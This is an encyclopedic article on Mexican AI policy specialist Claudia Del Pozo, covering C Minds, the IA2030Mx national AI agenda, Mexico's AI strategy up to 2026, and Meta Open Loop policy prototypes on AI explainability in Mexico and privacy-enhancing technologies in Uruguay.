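# Claudia Del Pozo: a career in Mexican AI policy

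## Education and rise at C Minds, 2016 to 2023

Claudia Del Pozo is a Mexico-based specialist in the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the laws, standards and institutional practices that shape how companies and governments use it. She joined the Mexican think tank C Minds in 2016 and founded her own think tank, the Eon Institute, in 2023. She appears in accounts of Latin American AI governance mainly for managing the national AI agenda of IA2030Mx, a coalition of Mexican organisations and experts, and for coordinating trials in Mexico and Uruguay in which companies tested draft rules on AI and privacy.

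Much of the public information about her career comes from speaker biographies. The fullest is the Wilson Center's *Claudia del Pozo*, a profile on the website of the Washington research institute. The Inter-American Dialogue's *Claudia del Pozo*, from another Washington policy organisation, repeats it almost word for word, so the two count as a single account, and one that probably came from Del Pozo herself, as speaker biographies usually do. (A programme coordinator at the Wilson Center had the same name. She is a different person.)

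### What C Minds is

Constanza Gómez Mont, a social entrepreneur with a background in urban development, founded C Minds. The biographical note to Gomez Mont's *Making Mexico's government more legitimate* (2017) calls her the co-founder of an "impact innovation agency", while later profiles, such as ITIF's *Constanza Gómez Mont*, call her the founder. C Minds has also changed how it describes itself. DRCLAS's *C Minds*, an undated internship notice posted by Harvard's centre for Latin American studies, describes it as a "tech4impact agency" with headquarters in San Francisco and a second office in Mexico City. In the World Economic Forum's *Constanza Gomez-Mont*, a first-person profile, the founder calls it a women-led "action tank" and a "think-and-do-tank".

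An agency works for paying clients, whereas readers tend to expect a think tank to choose its own questions. C Minds is somewhere between the two. Gómez Mont says she has advised bodies including the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), the World Bank, the United Nations, embassies, and national and city governments as a consultant. ITIF names the IDB, the UK government and the German development agency GIZ among her partners.

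A project at an organisation like C Minds usually begins with an outside partner that wants a question answered or an idea tried. Staff then do the research, run a pilot or bring officials and companies together, and turn the results into recommendations for a government. Interns' duties in the DRCLAS notice follow this pattern. They would research how different sectors use technology, analyse policy, draft recommendations, and help run events and write "collaboration and financing proposals". The work on proposals suggests that C Minds had to raise money project by project. Interns could work on subjects including AI in Mexico, blockchain in public services, open banking and local governments' digital plans.

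The Paris Peace Forum's *Tech4Nature Mexico* describes one pilot in which C Minds worked with the government of Yucatán, the conservation union IUCN, Huawei and local communities on AI systems that identify jaguars and other species from camera-trap images and sound recordings. The findings were meant to inform conservation policy and help people manage the ecosystems. C Minds cannot adopt conservation or AI policy itself, so its influence depends on whether an authority takes up its recommendations.

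### From Warwick to head of operations

Del Pozo graduated from Warwick Business School in the United Kingdom. The biographies that name the school do not give her degree subject or years of study. One of them, on WIRED en Español's (2023) site for its WIRED Summit in Mexico City, adds that she had worked at IBM in Germany, but gives no position or dates. She probably worked there before she joined C Minds in 2016, possibly on a student placement or in her first job after graduation.

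Little is documented about her earliest years at C Minds. By June 2019 she was its head of operations, or "Jefa de Operaciones" on her own slides. Her job evidently reached well beyond the internal management that the title suggests, since the surviving records from 2019 and 2020 are a conference talk and research publications.

The best documented of these publications is Gómez Mont, Del Pozo and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2020), a report for the IDB dated May 2020. Del Pozo is the second of its four authors. The report combines a regional overview with short accounts of twelve countries. It is part of fAIr LAC, an initiative that the IDB designed with C Minds and a group of regional experts to promote responsible uses of AI in social services. The bank and its partners planned to run pilot projects on public problems and build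 tools that would set minimum standards for data and models. They first needed to learn what governments and companies in the region were already doing, and the report was one of the first steps in finding out. It is stronger evidence of Del Pozo's work than a speaker biography because the bank's catalogue confirms its date and authorship, but it does not show how much of it she wrote.

She also contributed to *Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina y el Caribe. Ética, gobernanza y políticas* (2020), a book by Aguerre, Amunategui and colleagues on AI ethics, governance and policy in the region. The Universidad de San Andrés published it in Buenos Aires. Two of her co-authors on the IDB report, Gómez Mont and Ana Victoria Martín del Campo, also contributed.

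### The 2019 talk on AI and trade

Her slides for the third annual summit of the Global Trade and Innovation Policy Alliance, held in Mexico City, show most clearly what she was arguing before the pandemic. The alliance is a network of more than thirty think tanks in 22 countries. According to GTIPA (2019), its members believe that trade, globalisation and innovation can bring great benefits if governments play an active part. They met at the Mexican Senate, and the programme included closed-door conversations with senators.

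The advance agenda from the US think tank ITIF, *2019 Global Trade and Innovation Policy Alliance Summit* (2019), lists Del Pozo on a panel about technology, business models and global trade. The other speaker was Felipe Saxton, chief executive of Anastasia.AI. The Center for Global Enterprise, the moderator's organisation, later reported in *CGE Leads Supply Chain Discussion Among Global Think Tanks in Mexico City* (2019) that Saxton described how leading supply-chain companies were using AI. Del Pozo's slides covered a broader subject.

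Del Pozo's slide deck, *Inteligencia Artificial, Modelos de Negocio y Comercio Internacional*, consists of prompts, often only a few words to a slide, so a reader has to reconstruct the argument from their order. She began by asking how AI and other technologies were affecting business models and trade, what that meant for developing countries, Latin America and Mexico, and how far technology would change people's work. She then asked what productivity means and what value human beings have in society, which is a less usual question for a trade panel.

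The presentation then covered the case for adopting AI tools, which could strengthen people's capacities and increase innovation, production and efficiency. According to one slide, more than 25% of companies had already built AI into their processes and services, and 46% had at least one pilot project. Companies' two reasons for adopting AI were to keep a competitive advantage and to create new business models.

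The slides then cover difficulties. On one, Del Pozo wrote the right to privacy "VS" without naming what it was set against, and the next reads "+ 1% PIB" (the Spanish abbreviation for gross domestic product, or GDP). She may have meant that stronger privacy protection conflicts with faster growth, but without her spoken words this is a guess. The next difficulties are access to talent and then the inclusion of all productive sectors. The slides give two figures for inclusion, 50% of GDP and 25% with the word "computer". Since she closed on small and medium-sized enterprises, the figures probably mean that these firms produce about half of Mexico's GDP but only a quarter of them have a computer.

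She cited no source for these numbers, and they do not describe the same firms. If only a quarter of small companies own a computer, a quarter of all Mexican companies can hardly be running AI. The adoption figures presumably come from a survey of larger or foreign businesses. If so, the contrast supports her argument, because it shows how different those businesses were from the firms that make up much of the Mexican economy.

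On her last slide, she called for a policy for the digital transformation of small and medium-sized enterprises and an agenda to deal with ethical issues, but she did not propose regulating AI. In 2019 she was treating AI largely as a matter of economic development, in which the state's first job was to help smaller firms catch up. The ethics agenda had no stated content yet, but her next post gave her the chance to develop it.

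### The Eon Resilience Lab

C Minds set up the Eon Resilience Lab in 2020, and Del Pozo became its director, though the exact date of her appointment is unclear. The lab's web page, C Minds' *Futureproofing Society*, survives as a copy on an unrelated site. It traces the lab's origin to the pandemic, when staff saw technological change speed up in a "somewhat out-of-control" way. They wanted to equip every sector and individual to benefit from that change, and to bring Latin American practices into global discussions.

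The A+ Alliance's *Claudia Del Pozo*, her entry in a directory of people working on feminist AI, says that the team carried out research and pilot projects to develop public policy recommendations, and that it also produced reports and mappings. Gómez Mont adds in her World Economic Forum profile that the lab tested new ideas through policy prototypes, which are draft rules that volunteer companies try out before anyone adopts them. The two main prototypes, in Mexico and Uruguay, were part of Open Loop, a programme of the technology company Meta. The lab also took on at least four smaller projects.

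ImpactIA was aimed at public officials. The lab worked with GIZ and Mexico's foreign ministry to coordinate online sessions on what AI could do for public services, and it also offered policy recommendations. The project's stated aim was to speed up economic recovery after the pandemic. C Minds gives no figures for sessions or participants, so the project's scale and its effect on any ministry's plans are hard to judge.

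A second project concerned the metaverse, a term for shared virtual worlds that people enter through a headset or a screen. The lab was writing a report on its challenges and opportunities from a Latin American perspective, including predictions from senior experts in the region. Its partners were Meta and CETyS, an Argentine research centre on technology and society. Meta had renamed itself after the metaverse in 2021 and was spending heavily to build it. The report could still raise concerns that the company would otherwise have missed, but a reader would want to know who chose the experts and who approved the final text. C Minds describes the report on its page as still in preparation, so it is unclear from that page whether the partners later published it.

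The WIRED en Español biography is the source for the other two. Del Pozo was co-designing an agenda for the future of work in León, an industrial city in the state of Guanajuato, and working on a practical guide to help Latin American companies develop and adopt AI ethically. The León agenda applied the question about jobs from her 2019 slides to a single municipality, and the company guide was one way to make the ethics agenda she had called for more concrete. She had also just published an article in the digital magazine *Agua de Limón* on how automation and the standardisation of products affect gender equity.

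The biography for the September 2023 summit presents all this as current work, but the text is almost certainly older. The same paragraph has her leading the Mexican policy prototype with "Facebook", which was renamed Meta in October 2021, and elsewhere on the site she is already chief executive of the Eon Institute. The organisers seem to have reused a text from about 2020 or 2021. If so, it is decent evidence that she was running the lab by then and had begun work on the agenda and the guide. It does not show that she finished either, and it names no partner in León and no publisher for the guide. The lab's own page has a similar problem, since it announces the new Eon Institute while still listing the Uruguayan prototype among current projects.

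### The 2022 Women in AI recognition

In May 2022 Del Pozo received a special jury recognition at the Women in AI Awards North America, an online event run by an international network of women working in AI. The organisers' announcement, *Women in AI Awards Honor the Top Female Artificial Intelligence Innovators* (Ardalan, Clement et al., 2022), lists her as "Claudia May Del Pozo, Executive Director of the Eon Resilience Lab at C Minds". Other profiles from her time at the lab give her title as "director".

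The recognition was separate from the competitive prizes, which had eight categories, including entrepreneur, researcher and responsible AI leader of the year. The organisers chose fifteen women for it, five each from Mexico, Canada and the United States. Del Pozo was one of the five Mexican recipients, along with Lucía Tróchez Ardila, a programme director at C Minds, and Cristina Martínez Pinto, who had written the 2020 IDB report with Del Pozo and Gómez Mont and by then headed the PIT Policy Lab. The other two, Saiph Savage and Liliana Millán Núñez, had university affiliations.

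According to the Wilson Center profile, the honour was for "her central role in the Mexican AI ecosystem". Ardalan and colleagues gave no individual reasons for the special recognitions, so that wording is probably the profile's own. The list does support a more modest version of the claim, since three of the five Mexican recipients either worked at C Minds or had written with its founder, which suggests the organisation had standing in what was still a small professional circle. Del Pozo stayed at the lab for about another year, until it became the basis of the independent Eon Institute in the summer of 2023, and she kept a link to C Minds as a senior consultant.

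## The IA2030Mx coalition and the national AI agenda

C Minds probably owed part of its standing in Mexican AI circles to IA2030Mx, a multi-sector coalition it helped found in 2018. Such coalitions are voluntary groups of organisations from business, universities, civil society and often government. IA2030Mx is not a government body and cannot issue rules or oblige a ministry to act, although several international databases list its agenda as Mexico's national strategy.

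IA2030Mx includes universities, companies, start-ups, public agencies, media and individual practitioners, according to Flores's *Creating a national lead agency for artificial intelligence* (2025). Its members wanted to deepen the debate about AI and turn it into action, make knowledge of it accessible to everyone, and adapt the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, to Mexico. Flores, a computer engineer at the Autonomous University of Baja California, also credits the coalition with scholarships, training and groundbreaking university research. She gives no examples, so the coalition's written agenda is a better guide to what it achieved.

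### From the 2018 strategy to a coalition

The coalition grew out of work that the Mexican government began in 2017, under President Enrique Peña Nieto. The Mexican and UK governments commissioned C Minds and the British consultancy Oxford Insights to study how ready Mexico was for AI. The main account of this period, *Mexico: the story and lessons behind Latin America's first AI strategy*, is an insider's account, since Constanza Gómez Mont of C Minds wrote it with Zapata. It reports that the study drew on the views of more than 80 Mexican experts. The study recommended using AI in health, education and social care, teaching coding early in school, releasing reusable public data and writing ethical codes of practice. It also proposed new institutions, which DataGovHub's *Mexico AI Strategy* lists as a steering group, a national centre for AI research, and an Office for AI that would help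 government departments carry out the strategy.

In March 2018 the Office of the President launched a strategy with five actions: set up an AI sub-commission with seats for industry, universities and civil society; document how industry and government used AI; hold a public consultation on the study's longer-term recommendations; support Mexico's role in international forums; and try to keep the work going through changes of government. Zepeda (2019), in *Fourth Industrial Revolution*, counts Mexico as the tenth country to publish an AI strategy and the first in Latin America. But most of the actions were steps towards a policy, and the last one anticipated an official national AI policy that did not yet exist.

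That last action probably explains why the government wanted a coalition. Mexican presidents serve a single six-year term and an election was due in July 2018, so a project that depended on the president's office might not survive the year, while a group of outside organisations could continue.

Accounts differ on who founded IA2030Mx. Zapata and Gomez-Mont write that the government launched the coalition with partners from industry, civil society and academia, and they count ten original institutions. The OECD's *Mexican National AI Agenda*, an entry in a database of AI policies, gives the number as nine and calls IA2030Mx a "citizen coalition". The tenth may have been the government. C Minds was one of the founders. The coalition later grew to more than 110 participating institutions.

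### How the coalition wrote the agenda

President Andrés Manuel López Obrador took office in December 2018, and much of the federal work on digital policy stopped. The coalition began developing its own recommendations in late 2019. C Minds chaired six working groups, which covered ethics; governance and public services; research and development; skills and education; data, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity; and Mexicans abroad.

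More than 400 people contributed to the agenda, according to a 2024 UNESCO assessment hosted by UN Mexico. That figure does not separate people who drafted text from people who only commented. A short version of the agenda dates from 2019. The coalition released the full version in late 2020, according to *Recomendaciones que emite el Consejo Consultivo del Instituto Federal de Telecomunicaciones*, a document from the telecommunications regulator's advisory council.

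Five of the six themes closely match the areas of the 2018 study, and the sixth, on Mexicans abroad, is new. The agenda therefore continued work that C Minds had already done for the two governments, but with a much larger group. The OECD entry describes the agenda as an action plan for government, universities, civil society and industry. It aimed to make companies more competitive, reduce inequality and lay the foundations for ethical uses of AI.

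The agenda also set out how to measure progress. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve countries' documents to find measures that Brazil could use. It found that only Mexico, Argentina, Canada, Germany and South Korea used indicators systematically. The Mexican agenda had indicators for every theme, with particular emphasis on improving people's well-being through better public services.

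Seven of its indicators were missing from the list of 56 with which the Brazilian researchers had started. They would count:

- AI courses and certifications
- scholarships related to AI
- people from minorities involved in AI
- public and private money for AI research and development, and its distribution
- research centres, companies and public agencies that develop or use AI
- AI projects with a social purpose
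- experts whom Mexico had attracted or brought home

The last of these suggests what the theme of Mexicans abroad was for: the coalition saw emigrants as talent that the country could recover.

These seven mostly measure activity. A rise in the number of courses would not show that students had learnt enough to do useful work, and some of the agencies using AI might be using it badly. The figures would still have let outsiders check whether anyone was acting on the agenda, if someone collected and published them. According to the OECD entry, the coalition's board writes a progress report and an evaluation has taken place, but the results are not public. The entry also gives an estimated budget of €120,000 a year, which might pay for a small secretariat but not for scholarships or research centres on a national scale.

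### Del Pozo's part

Profiles of Del Pozo say that she "managed" the agenda. A contributor biography in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), published within about a year of the agenda, says more specifically that she "coordinated and co-authored" it. C Minds chaired all six groups, and Del Pozo was its head of operations in 2019, so she was well placed to keep the groups on schedule and combine their drafts into one document.

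It is unclear how much Del Pozo wrote or whether she also handled outreach. The contributor's biography is no more independent than her speaker profiles, and an OECD reference list credits the agenda only to the coalition. Gómez Mont shared in the work, at least as head of the organisation that chaired the groups. Cristina Martínez Pinto, who co-wrote the IDB report, may also have contributed, but I found no clear record of it.

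Mexico became one of the first ten countries to have an AI strategy with the government's strategy of March 2018, though the same biography credits the agenda. It dates from late 2020, and Pelissari and colleagues note that more than 30 countries and regions had strategies by 2021, so the agenda could hardly have put Mexico in the first ten.

### A national strategy only on paper

No federal government adopted the agenda, but some sources abroad treated it as Mexico's official strategy. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a widely used survey of the field, lists the 2019 short version as such. Pelissari and colleagues compare the full version with government-issued documents. The OECD entry classes the agenda as an active national strategy, names the economy ministry and IA2030Mx as the responsible organisations, and gives the five actions of the 2018 strategy as its objectives. An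 archive record at the Australian National University, *Agenda Nacional Mexicana de Inteligencia Artificial*, correctly classes it as a civil-society document but wrongly lists the OECD as its author and 2018 as its year.

Mexico had lost ground. The UNESCO assessment found that the country had no concrete AI plan or strategy in 2024. The government's digital strategy for 2021 to 2024 addressed austerity, internet coverage and the use of computers in federal offices, but not AI. A Latin American index gave Mexico 8.33 points out of 100 for strategy, mainly because it had none in force.

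Oxford Insights' index of governments' readiness for AI shows the same decline. Mexico ranked 22nd of 35 countries in 2017 and 68th of 193 in 2023. Slides from Secihti, the federal science ministry, describe a fall of 46 places, but that figure exaggerates the decline because the 2023 index covered far more countries. All thirteen countries that ranked below Mexico in 2017 had overtaken it by 2023, which is a fairer measure.

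### The Alianza's proposal for 2024 to 2030

A different body, the Alianza Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (National Alliance for Artificial Intelligence, ANIA), tried again in 2024. The acronym causes confusion because Secihti's slides also use it for the coalition's 2020 agenda. The OECD names the alliance as one of the bodies responsible for carrying out that agenda.

The alliance coordinated a proposed national AI agenda for 2024 to 2030 in collaboration with UNESCO, according to the OECD's *AI initiatives from Mexico*. The proposal is cited under the name of Alejandra Lagunes, then a senator, who had coordinated the national digital strategy under Peña Nieto. Its recommendations to the next federal administration were to include AI in the National Development Plan and the digital strategy, teach AI at every level of education, provide continuing training for workers, increase research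 funding, establish centres of excellence, and create controlled spaces for testing cybersecurity innovations.

In *Imaginarios de la inteligencia artificial en México*, Robles Belmont and Sued (2026), of Mexico's national university, compared the proposal with two OECD documents and concluded that it treats AI as something for Mexico to adopt more than to develop. The proposal does not prioritize large-scale computing power, makes attracting private investment the state's main job, and relies on public awareness more than regulation to limit harm. The researchers argue that this makes it easier for foreign capital to enter than for Mexico to build its own scientific capacity. The criticism is fair on computing, since a country that cannot train or run large models has to rent that ability from someone else. But the alliance had no public money to commit, and a new government might have found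 it easier to ignore a plan that depended on very large public investment.

### Federal policy by 2026

President Claudia Sheinbaum's government has since moved towards public computing. In July 2026 Secihti (2026) described a national cluster for high-performance computing and AI, and a national supercomputer, Coatlicue, still in development. Officials presented both as ways to strengthen Mexican research and innovation.

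In January 2026 the science ministry, Secihti, and the federal digital agency, ATDT, also presented a declaration on ethics and good practice in AI. Secihti and ATDT's *Presentan Declaración de ética y buenas prácticas para el uso y desarrollo* (2026) calls the declaration a roadmap for policy decisions. The declaration builds on the Chapultepec Principles, which call for transparency, human supervision and explainable automated decisions. Such a declaration can guide officials, but it does not normally give citizens or companies enforceable rights or duties.

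Buenrostro Mercado, of the public research centre INFOTEC, wrote in an article accepted in January 2026 that Mexico still had no national instrument to coordinate its AI efforts. Slides from gLOCAL Evaluation Week in June 2026 describe a "Plan Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial" to strengthen national capacities and encourage the use of AI in government. It is unclear whether the government has formally issued the plan.

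Legislators have been more active but have achieved less. An October 2023 bill would have created a Mexican agency for AI development, with a fourteen-member board under the country's president, and tasked it with writing a national strategy. Flores describes the agency in her summary as already created, but her main text makes clear that it was only proposed. UNESCO counted several other AI bills that year and noted that some sponsors had withdrawn theirs. A bill for a federal AI law appeared in the lower house's gazette in April 2025 (Cámara de Diputados, 2025). In February 2026 a senator from the governing party proposed another, set out in *Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (Ruiz Ruiz, 2026). Both are bills, though their titles could suggest they are enacted laws.

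### What the coalition could change without a mandate

The regulator's advisory council had already said, apparently in 2021, that the work of universities and business groups on AI was welcome but insufficient without continuous, coordinated government action. The next few years supported this view. Mexico fell behind its neighbours even though the coalition had a plan, indicators and more than 110 participating institutions.

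The coalition's defenders can argue that it kept proposals and expertise available while the government was inactive. Zapata and Gomez-Mont say that members took part in work on legislation, and the UNESCO assessment lists the energy of universities, civil society and companies among Mexico's strengths. The science ministry's slides from June 2025 mention the 2020 agenda, so at least some federal officials knew of it. But there is no sign that they used it for the 2026 declaration or the supercomputer. Shared themes such as ethics and skills are weak evidence of influence, because almost every AI strategy includes them.

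The evidence that the coalition's expertise influenced later work is stronger than the evidence that its document did. Lagunes brought her experience of the 2018 strategy to the alliance, although she could have done so without IA2030Mx. Martínez Pinto helped draft the Guanajuato state government's *Hoja de Ruta Inteligencia Artificial Guanajuato*, a 2024 roadmap prepared through workshops with different sectors, much as the coalition had worked through groups. In this case, however, the government published the result as its own.

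## Testing draft rules with companies in Mexico and Uruguay

Del Pozo's next large projects were much narrower than the national agenda. In 2021 ten Mexican companies tested draft rules on explaining AI systems, and in 2022 and 2023 ten organisations in Uruguay tested a guide to protecting personal data. Her lab at C Minds helped run both projects. The Inter-American Dialogue profile calls each one a "sandbox". Open Loop, the Meta programme that included both, calls them policy prototypes, as does the older WIRED en Español biography for the Mexican one. The difference matters because "sandbox" suggests that a regulator was in charge and that the companies may have had some relief from the law.

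### Sandboxes and policy prototypes

In computing, a sandbox is an isolated environment where engineers can run untrusted software without endangering the rest of a system. Financial regulators borrowed the word. *Experimenting with experimentation* (Babwah Brennen and Perault, 2024) traces the modern regulatory sandbox to a programme that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority started in 2016. Admitted firms can test new financial products on real customers while the authority's staff advise them. The authority can sometimes waive, modify or promise not to enforce one of its own rules for the test, but it cannot excuse a firm from laws outside its remit.

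Camacho Gutiérrez (2025), in *Sandboxes para la IA en países de América Latina y Europa*, a study for the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, identifies three essential elements of a sandbox from the academic literature. The regulator takes an active part and expects to learn from the trial. It makes testing attractive, usually by relaxing a rule or reducing the threat of a penalty. The trial also has terms for entering, taking part, leaving and sharing information. In the four European sandboxes she examined, however, regulators mainly gave participants individual guidance on the law, and Spain's decree leaves participants liable for harm to third parties. A trial without exemptions can therefore still be a sandbox, provided a regulator supervises it.

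A policy prototype tests a draft rule, rather than a product, by having companies apply it to systems they already have. Existing law still binds the companies, which makes the exercise safer for the public than a sandbox that relaxes consumer protection, a common criticism of sandboxes. But the draft has no legal force, so the trial cannot show how companies would behave if they faced a fine.

Meta, then called Facebook, set out its method for testing draft rules in *Introducing Open Loop, a global program bridging tech and policy innovation* (2021). The organisers draft a prototype rule, and companies apply it to their own products and report how clear, applicable and effective it is. The organisers then revise the draft and send recommendations to policymakers. In Open Loop's first trial, in Europe in late 2020, ten AI businesses received a mock law requiring risk assessments, along with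 a practical guide to carrying them out.

### Mexico: explaining AI systems

Meta, C Minds and the IDB ran the Mexican trial from February to August 2021, according to Meta's Open Loop in *AI Transparency & Explainability*. INAI, then Mexico's authority for transparency and personal data protection, supported the trial. The IDB took part through fAIr LAC, the responsible-AI initiative for which Del Pozo had already co-written a regional report.

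The partners drafted a governance framework on AI transparency and explainability, and a playbook to help companies apply it. Transparency means telling people that an AI system is in use and how it works, and explainability means giving them understandable reasons for its outputs. The draft framework covered AI systems in general, including those that make decisions automatically. Ten Mexican companies that used AI then tried it and gave feedback.

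Suppose an online lender tests a draft rule that requires it to explain every automated refusal. Its staff must first decide which refusals count as automated. If they cannot agree about cases that an employee briefly reviews, the wording is unclear. They must then find out why the model refused an applicant. That may take minutes with a simple scoring formula, but an engineer might need days with a more complex model, so the same rule can require far more work from one company than another. Finally, the applicant has to understand the explanation. "Your application did not meet our criteria" technically gives a reason, but it does not help the applicant correct a mistake or decide whether to apply again.

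Open Loop published its report in August 2023. The main recommendations concern the same problems:

- Companies should communicate clearly how their systems work, so that users and other affected people can understand them.
- The benefits of transparency and explainability should outweigh the cost and effort of providing them.
- Explanations should be concise and easy to understand, and should cover both the reasons for a decision and the way the system processes data.
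- Companies should build explanations into the product itself, through notifications, messages and visual aids.

The last is the most practical, since few people will look for an explanation in a long privacy policy. The cost test is harder to apply. The company pays for an explanation, but much of the benefit goes to the customer, so a company that weighs cost against benefit on its own will tend to explain too little. A regulator would have to say whose benefits count and who decides.

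Open Loop's summary of the project does not include compliance costs, clarity ratings or the number of companies that struggled with a provision. It also does not mention tests with the companies' customers, the people the explanations are for. The recommendations are sensible design advice, but they do not establish how much a transparency law would cost Mexican businesses or how much better informed people would be.

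"Policy prototype" is the right term for this project because the companies were testing a draft rule, INAI supported the project but did not organise it, and Open Loop mentions no legal relief. Camacho Gutiérrez's survey lists Mexico's AI sandbox as not yet deployed as of May 2024, but that entry refers to a different idea, a space for researchers and industry to exchange data safely, which the 2018 study by C Minds and Oxford Insights had proposed. Colombia's data protection authority did run a sandbox at about the same time as the project, with two rounds in 2021 and 2022 on building privacy into AI projects from the start.

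Open Loop's sister project in Singapore started from a stronger position. In *AI Transparency & Explainability through Policy Prototyping*, Meta's Open Loop describes how twelve companies from the Asia-Pacific region tested a prototype based on the government's own AI governance framework and self-assessment guide. Two public authorities were partners and could revise their own documents in light of the results. Mexico had no equivalent framework, so the partners there had to hope that an authority would take up a text they had written themselves.

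The Mexican report also came out two years after the trial ended. By then, ChatGPT had appeared and public debate had moved to generative AI, which raises different questions from a credit decision. The programme for WIRED's Mexico City summit in September 2023 listed Del Pozo and Jonathan Mendoza, INAI's secretary for data protection, on a panel about whether generative AI could be regulated. The two organisations were evidently still in contact, but there is no sign that INAI turned the prototype into official guidance.

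### Uruguay: choosing a privacy technique

The second trial dealt with privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs), which let organisations use data while lowering the risk that anyone can identify the people in it. Ten organisations tested a draft playbook between September 2022 and April 2023. According to its 2024 report, *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Meta's Open Loop led the work with the Eon Resilience Lab, in collaboration with the IDB and two public bodies: AGESIC, which is responsible for digital government, and URCDP, the data protection regulator. The researchers used desk research, interviews, surveys and workshops.

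The playbook was meant to help organisations choose a suitable technique for meeting data protection requirements. No technique suits every use. For example, a hypothetical pharmacy chain in Montevideo might want to give a university its sales records so that researchers can forecast demand for medicines. The chain would begin by asking what the researchers need, who else might see the data and what those people might already know.

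Deleting customers' names would not make the records anonymous. If 1,500 women in one district shopped at the chain and their ages were spread evenly over 80 years, there would be about 29,000 possible dates of birth, and roughly 95% of the women would share theirs with no one else in the group. Anyone who knew a neighbour's date of birth could probably find her record and see what she had bought. If the chain replaced dates of birth with ten-year age bands, each band would contain nearly 190 women, so knowing a woman's date of birth would no longer be enough to identify her record.

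A rare medicine could still identify a customer. If only one woman in an age band buys it, someone who knows about her illness can find her record and see her other purchases. The chain should then ask whether the university needs individual records at all. Weekly totals are probably enough for forecasting, and the chain could protect them with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results look almost the same whether or not any one person is in the data. If each customer adds at most one to a total, noise that typically shifts it by one or two makes little difference to a figure of 400 but makes a single purchase hard to detect.

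The answer would change with the task. If the chain and a hospital wanted to analyse their combined records, they might use secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. This method is harder to set up, and a small company may not have the staff to do it.

This kind of reasoning is close to Open Loop's main recommendation, a flexible, risk-based approach to anonymisation. An organisation would judge from the facts of each case whether people who might realistically gain access to the data could re-identify anyone. The second recommendation was that policymakers make clear that organisations may process data to make it less identifiable. Removing identifiers is itself a use of personal data, so a cautious lawyer might advise against it if the law does not plainly allow it.

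The report also called for more discussion between government, companies and other groups, partly to agree on what counts as a PET. It suggested public funding for open-source tools so that small and medium-sized organisations would not have to build their own. It encouraged policymakers to explore these subjects further in regulatory sandboxes.

That last recommendation is good evidence that the Uruguayan project was not a sandbox. There is a stronger case for calling it one than there was in Mexico, because the data protection regulator, URCDP, collaborated on it. But the organisations were testing a guide, and Open Loop does not describe URCDP as supervising their products or suspending any rule. In a sandbox, URCDP could have examined the pharmacy chain's finished dataset and told the chain whether it still counted as personal data, which is what a company most needs to know before sharing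 it.

Meta's Open Loop ran a twin project in Brazil over the same months, with nine organisations and a different local partner. The five recommendations in its Brazilian summary, also titled *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, have the same wording as the five for Uruguay. *Welcome to Open Loop* presents the Uruguayan recommendations as suited to the country's "unique context", which is hard to believe when the texts are identical. Companies in both countries may have had the same problems, since the techniques and many of the legal questions are similar, but the organisers probably wrote one set of conclusions for both projects. It is therefore unclear how much the ten Uruguayan organisations influenced the recommendations.

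### Del Pozo's role and the EU consultation

Open Loop's summaries name organisations but no individual staff, so the evidence for Del Pozo's part comes from her profiles. WIRED en Español says she led the Mexican prototype, and the Inter-American Dialogue profile says she "coordinated" both projects. These claims are credible because Open Loop names the Eon Resilience Lab, which she directed throughout both trials, as a partner in each country. Coordination probably meant recruiting companies, keeping the partners in agreement and organising the feedback. It is unclear how much of the Mexican framework or the Uruguayan playbook she wrote herself.

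The Inter-American Dialogue profile also mentions that she took part in a "multi-party consultation on AI governance for the EU AI Act", the European Union's main law on AI. It does not name the organiser. Open Loop is a likely candidate, since she was working with it when it ran a large programme on the draft Act. Meta's *Testing the EU's AI Act's Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (2023) reports that more than 50 European companies took part. They tested whether selected requirements were clear and feasible. Other parts of the programme examined the Act's planned sandboxes and its definitions of who provides and who uses an AI system.

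There is no direct evidence that she was involved. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Meta's Open Loop, lists Malta's digital innovation authority and the Estonian government as partners, with support from Considerati and Hyve Innovate, and does not mention C Minds. The programme consulted experts as well as companies, so she could have taken part as an expert. She reports having contributed to some consultation on the Act, but the profile's wording would fit the European Commission's own public consultations equally well, and those were open to people outside Europe.

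### Meta's interest, small samples and the end of INAI

The most serious objection to both trials is that Meta helped to design and test rules that could apply to Meta. The company uses automated systems to select posts and advertisements and holds a very large amount of personal data, so flexible standards for explanations and anonymisation would suit it. Data that counts as anonymous generally falls outside data protection law, so an easier test for anonymity would leave companies free to use more data.

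Meta's Open Loop also campaigns for particular policies. After workshops in Europe in 2025, it called for "urgent and ambitious reform" of digital rules and a move away from what it called a "zero-risk" approach to enforcement. A programme with that aim may still run a fair trial, but it has a reason to focus more on a rule's drawbacks than on its benefits.

Defenders can reply that public authorities were involved in both countries and that Open Loop published its methods and conclusions, so anyone can challenge them. Many privacy specialists with no connection to Meta also favour judging the realistic risk of re-identification, as the recommendations do, since a standard of zero risk would leave very little useful data that counted as anonymous. These are good replies to the charge that Meta simply wrote rules for itself, but they are weaker on the choice of subject and the framing of the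 questions, which a sponsor can use to influence the result without changing any answers. Uruguay's regulator was a full collaborator and could have objected to a slanted draft, but INAI's "support" is too vague a term to show that it had the same opportunity.

The samples were also small. Ten companies are enough to find a confusing sentence, because if three misread it, others will too, but they are too few to show that a rule is workable across an economy. Even if ten companies chosen at random all managed to comply, as many as about a quarter of companies in the country might still be unable to, at 95% confidence. Volunteers are not a random sample, because a company that offers staff time to a project on responsible AI probably has more interest in the subject, and more capacity to comply, than one that declines. The organisers could have reduced the problem by including reluctant firms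 and asking customers whether the explanations helped them.

In Mexico the project also lost its most likely official user, INAI. The Senate voted in November 2024 to abolish it and six other autonomous bodies (Latinoamérica21, *Governance or simulation?*, 2025), and the change took effect in 2025. The reform's supporters argued that the government needed the 4 billion pesos a year that INAI cost for higher priorities, and that other agencies could do the work more efficiently. *Datos abiertos en México* (Alpizar Vázquez, 2025) treats the change as an interruption of the country's progress on open data.

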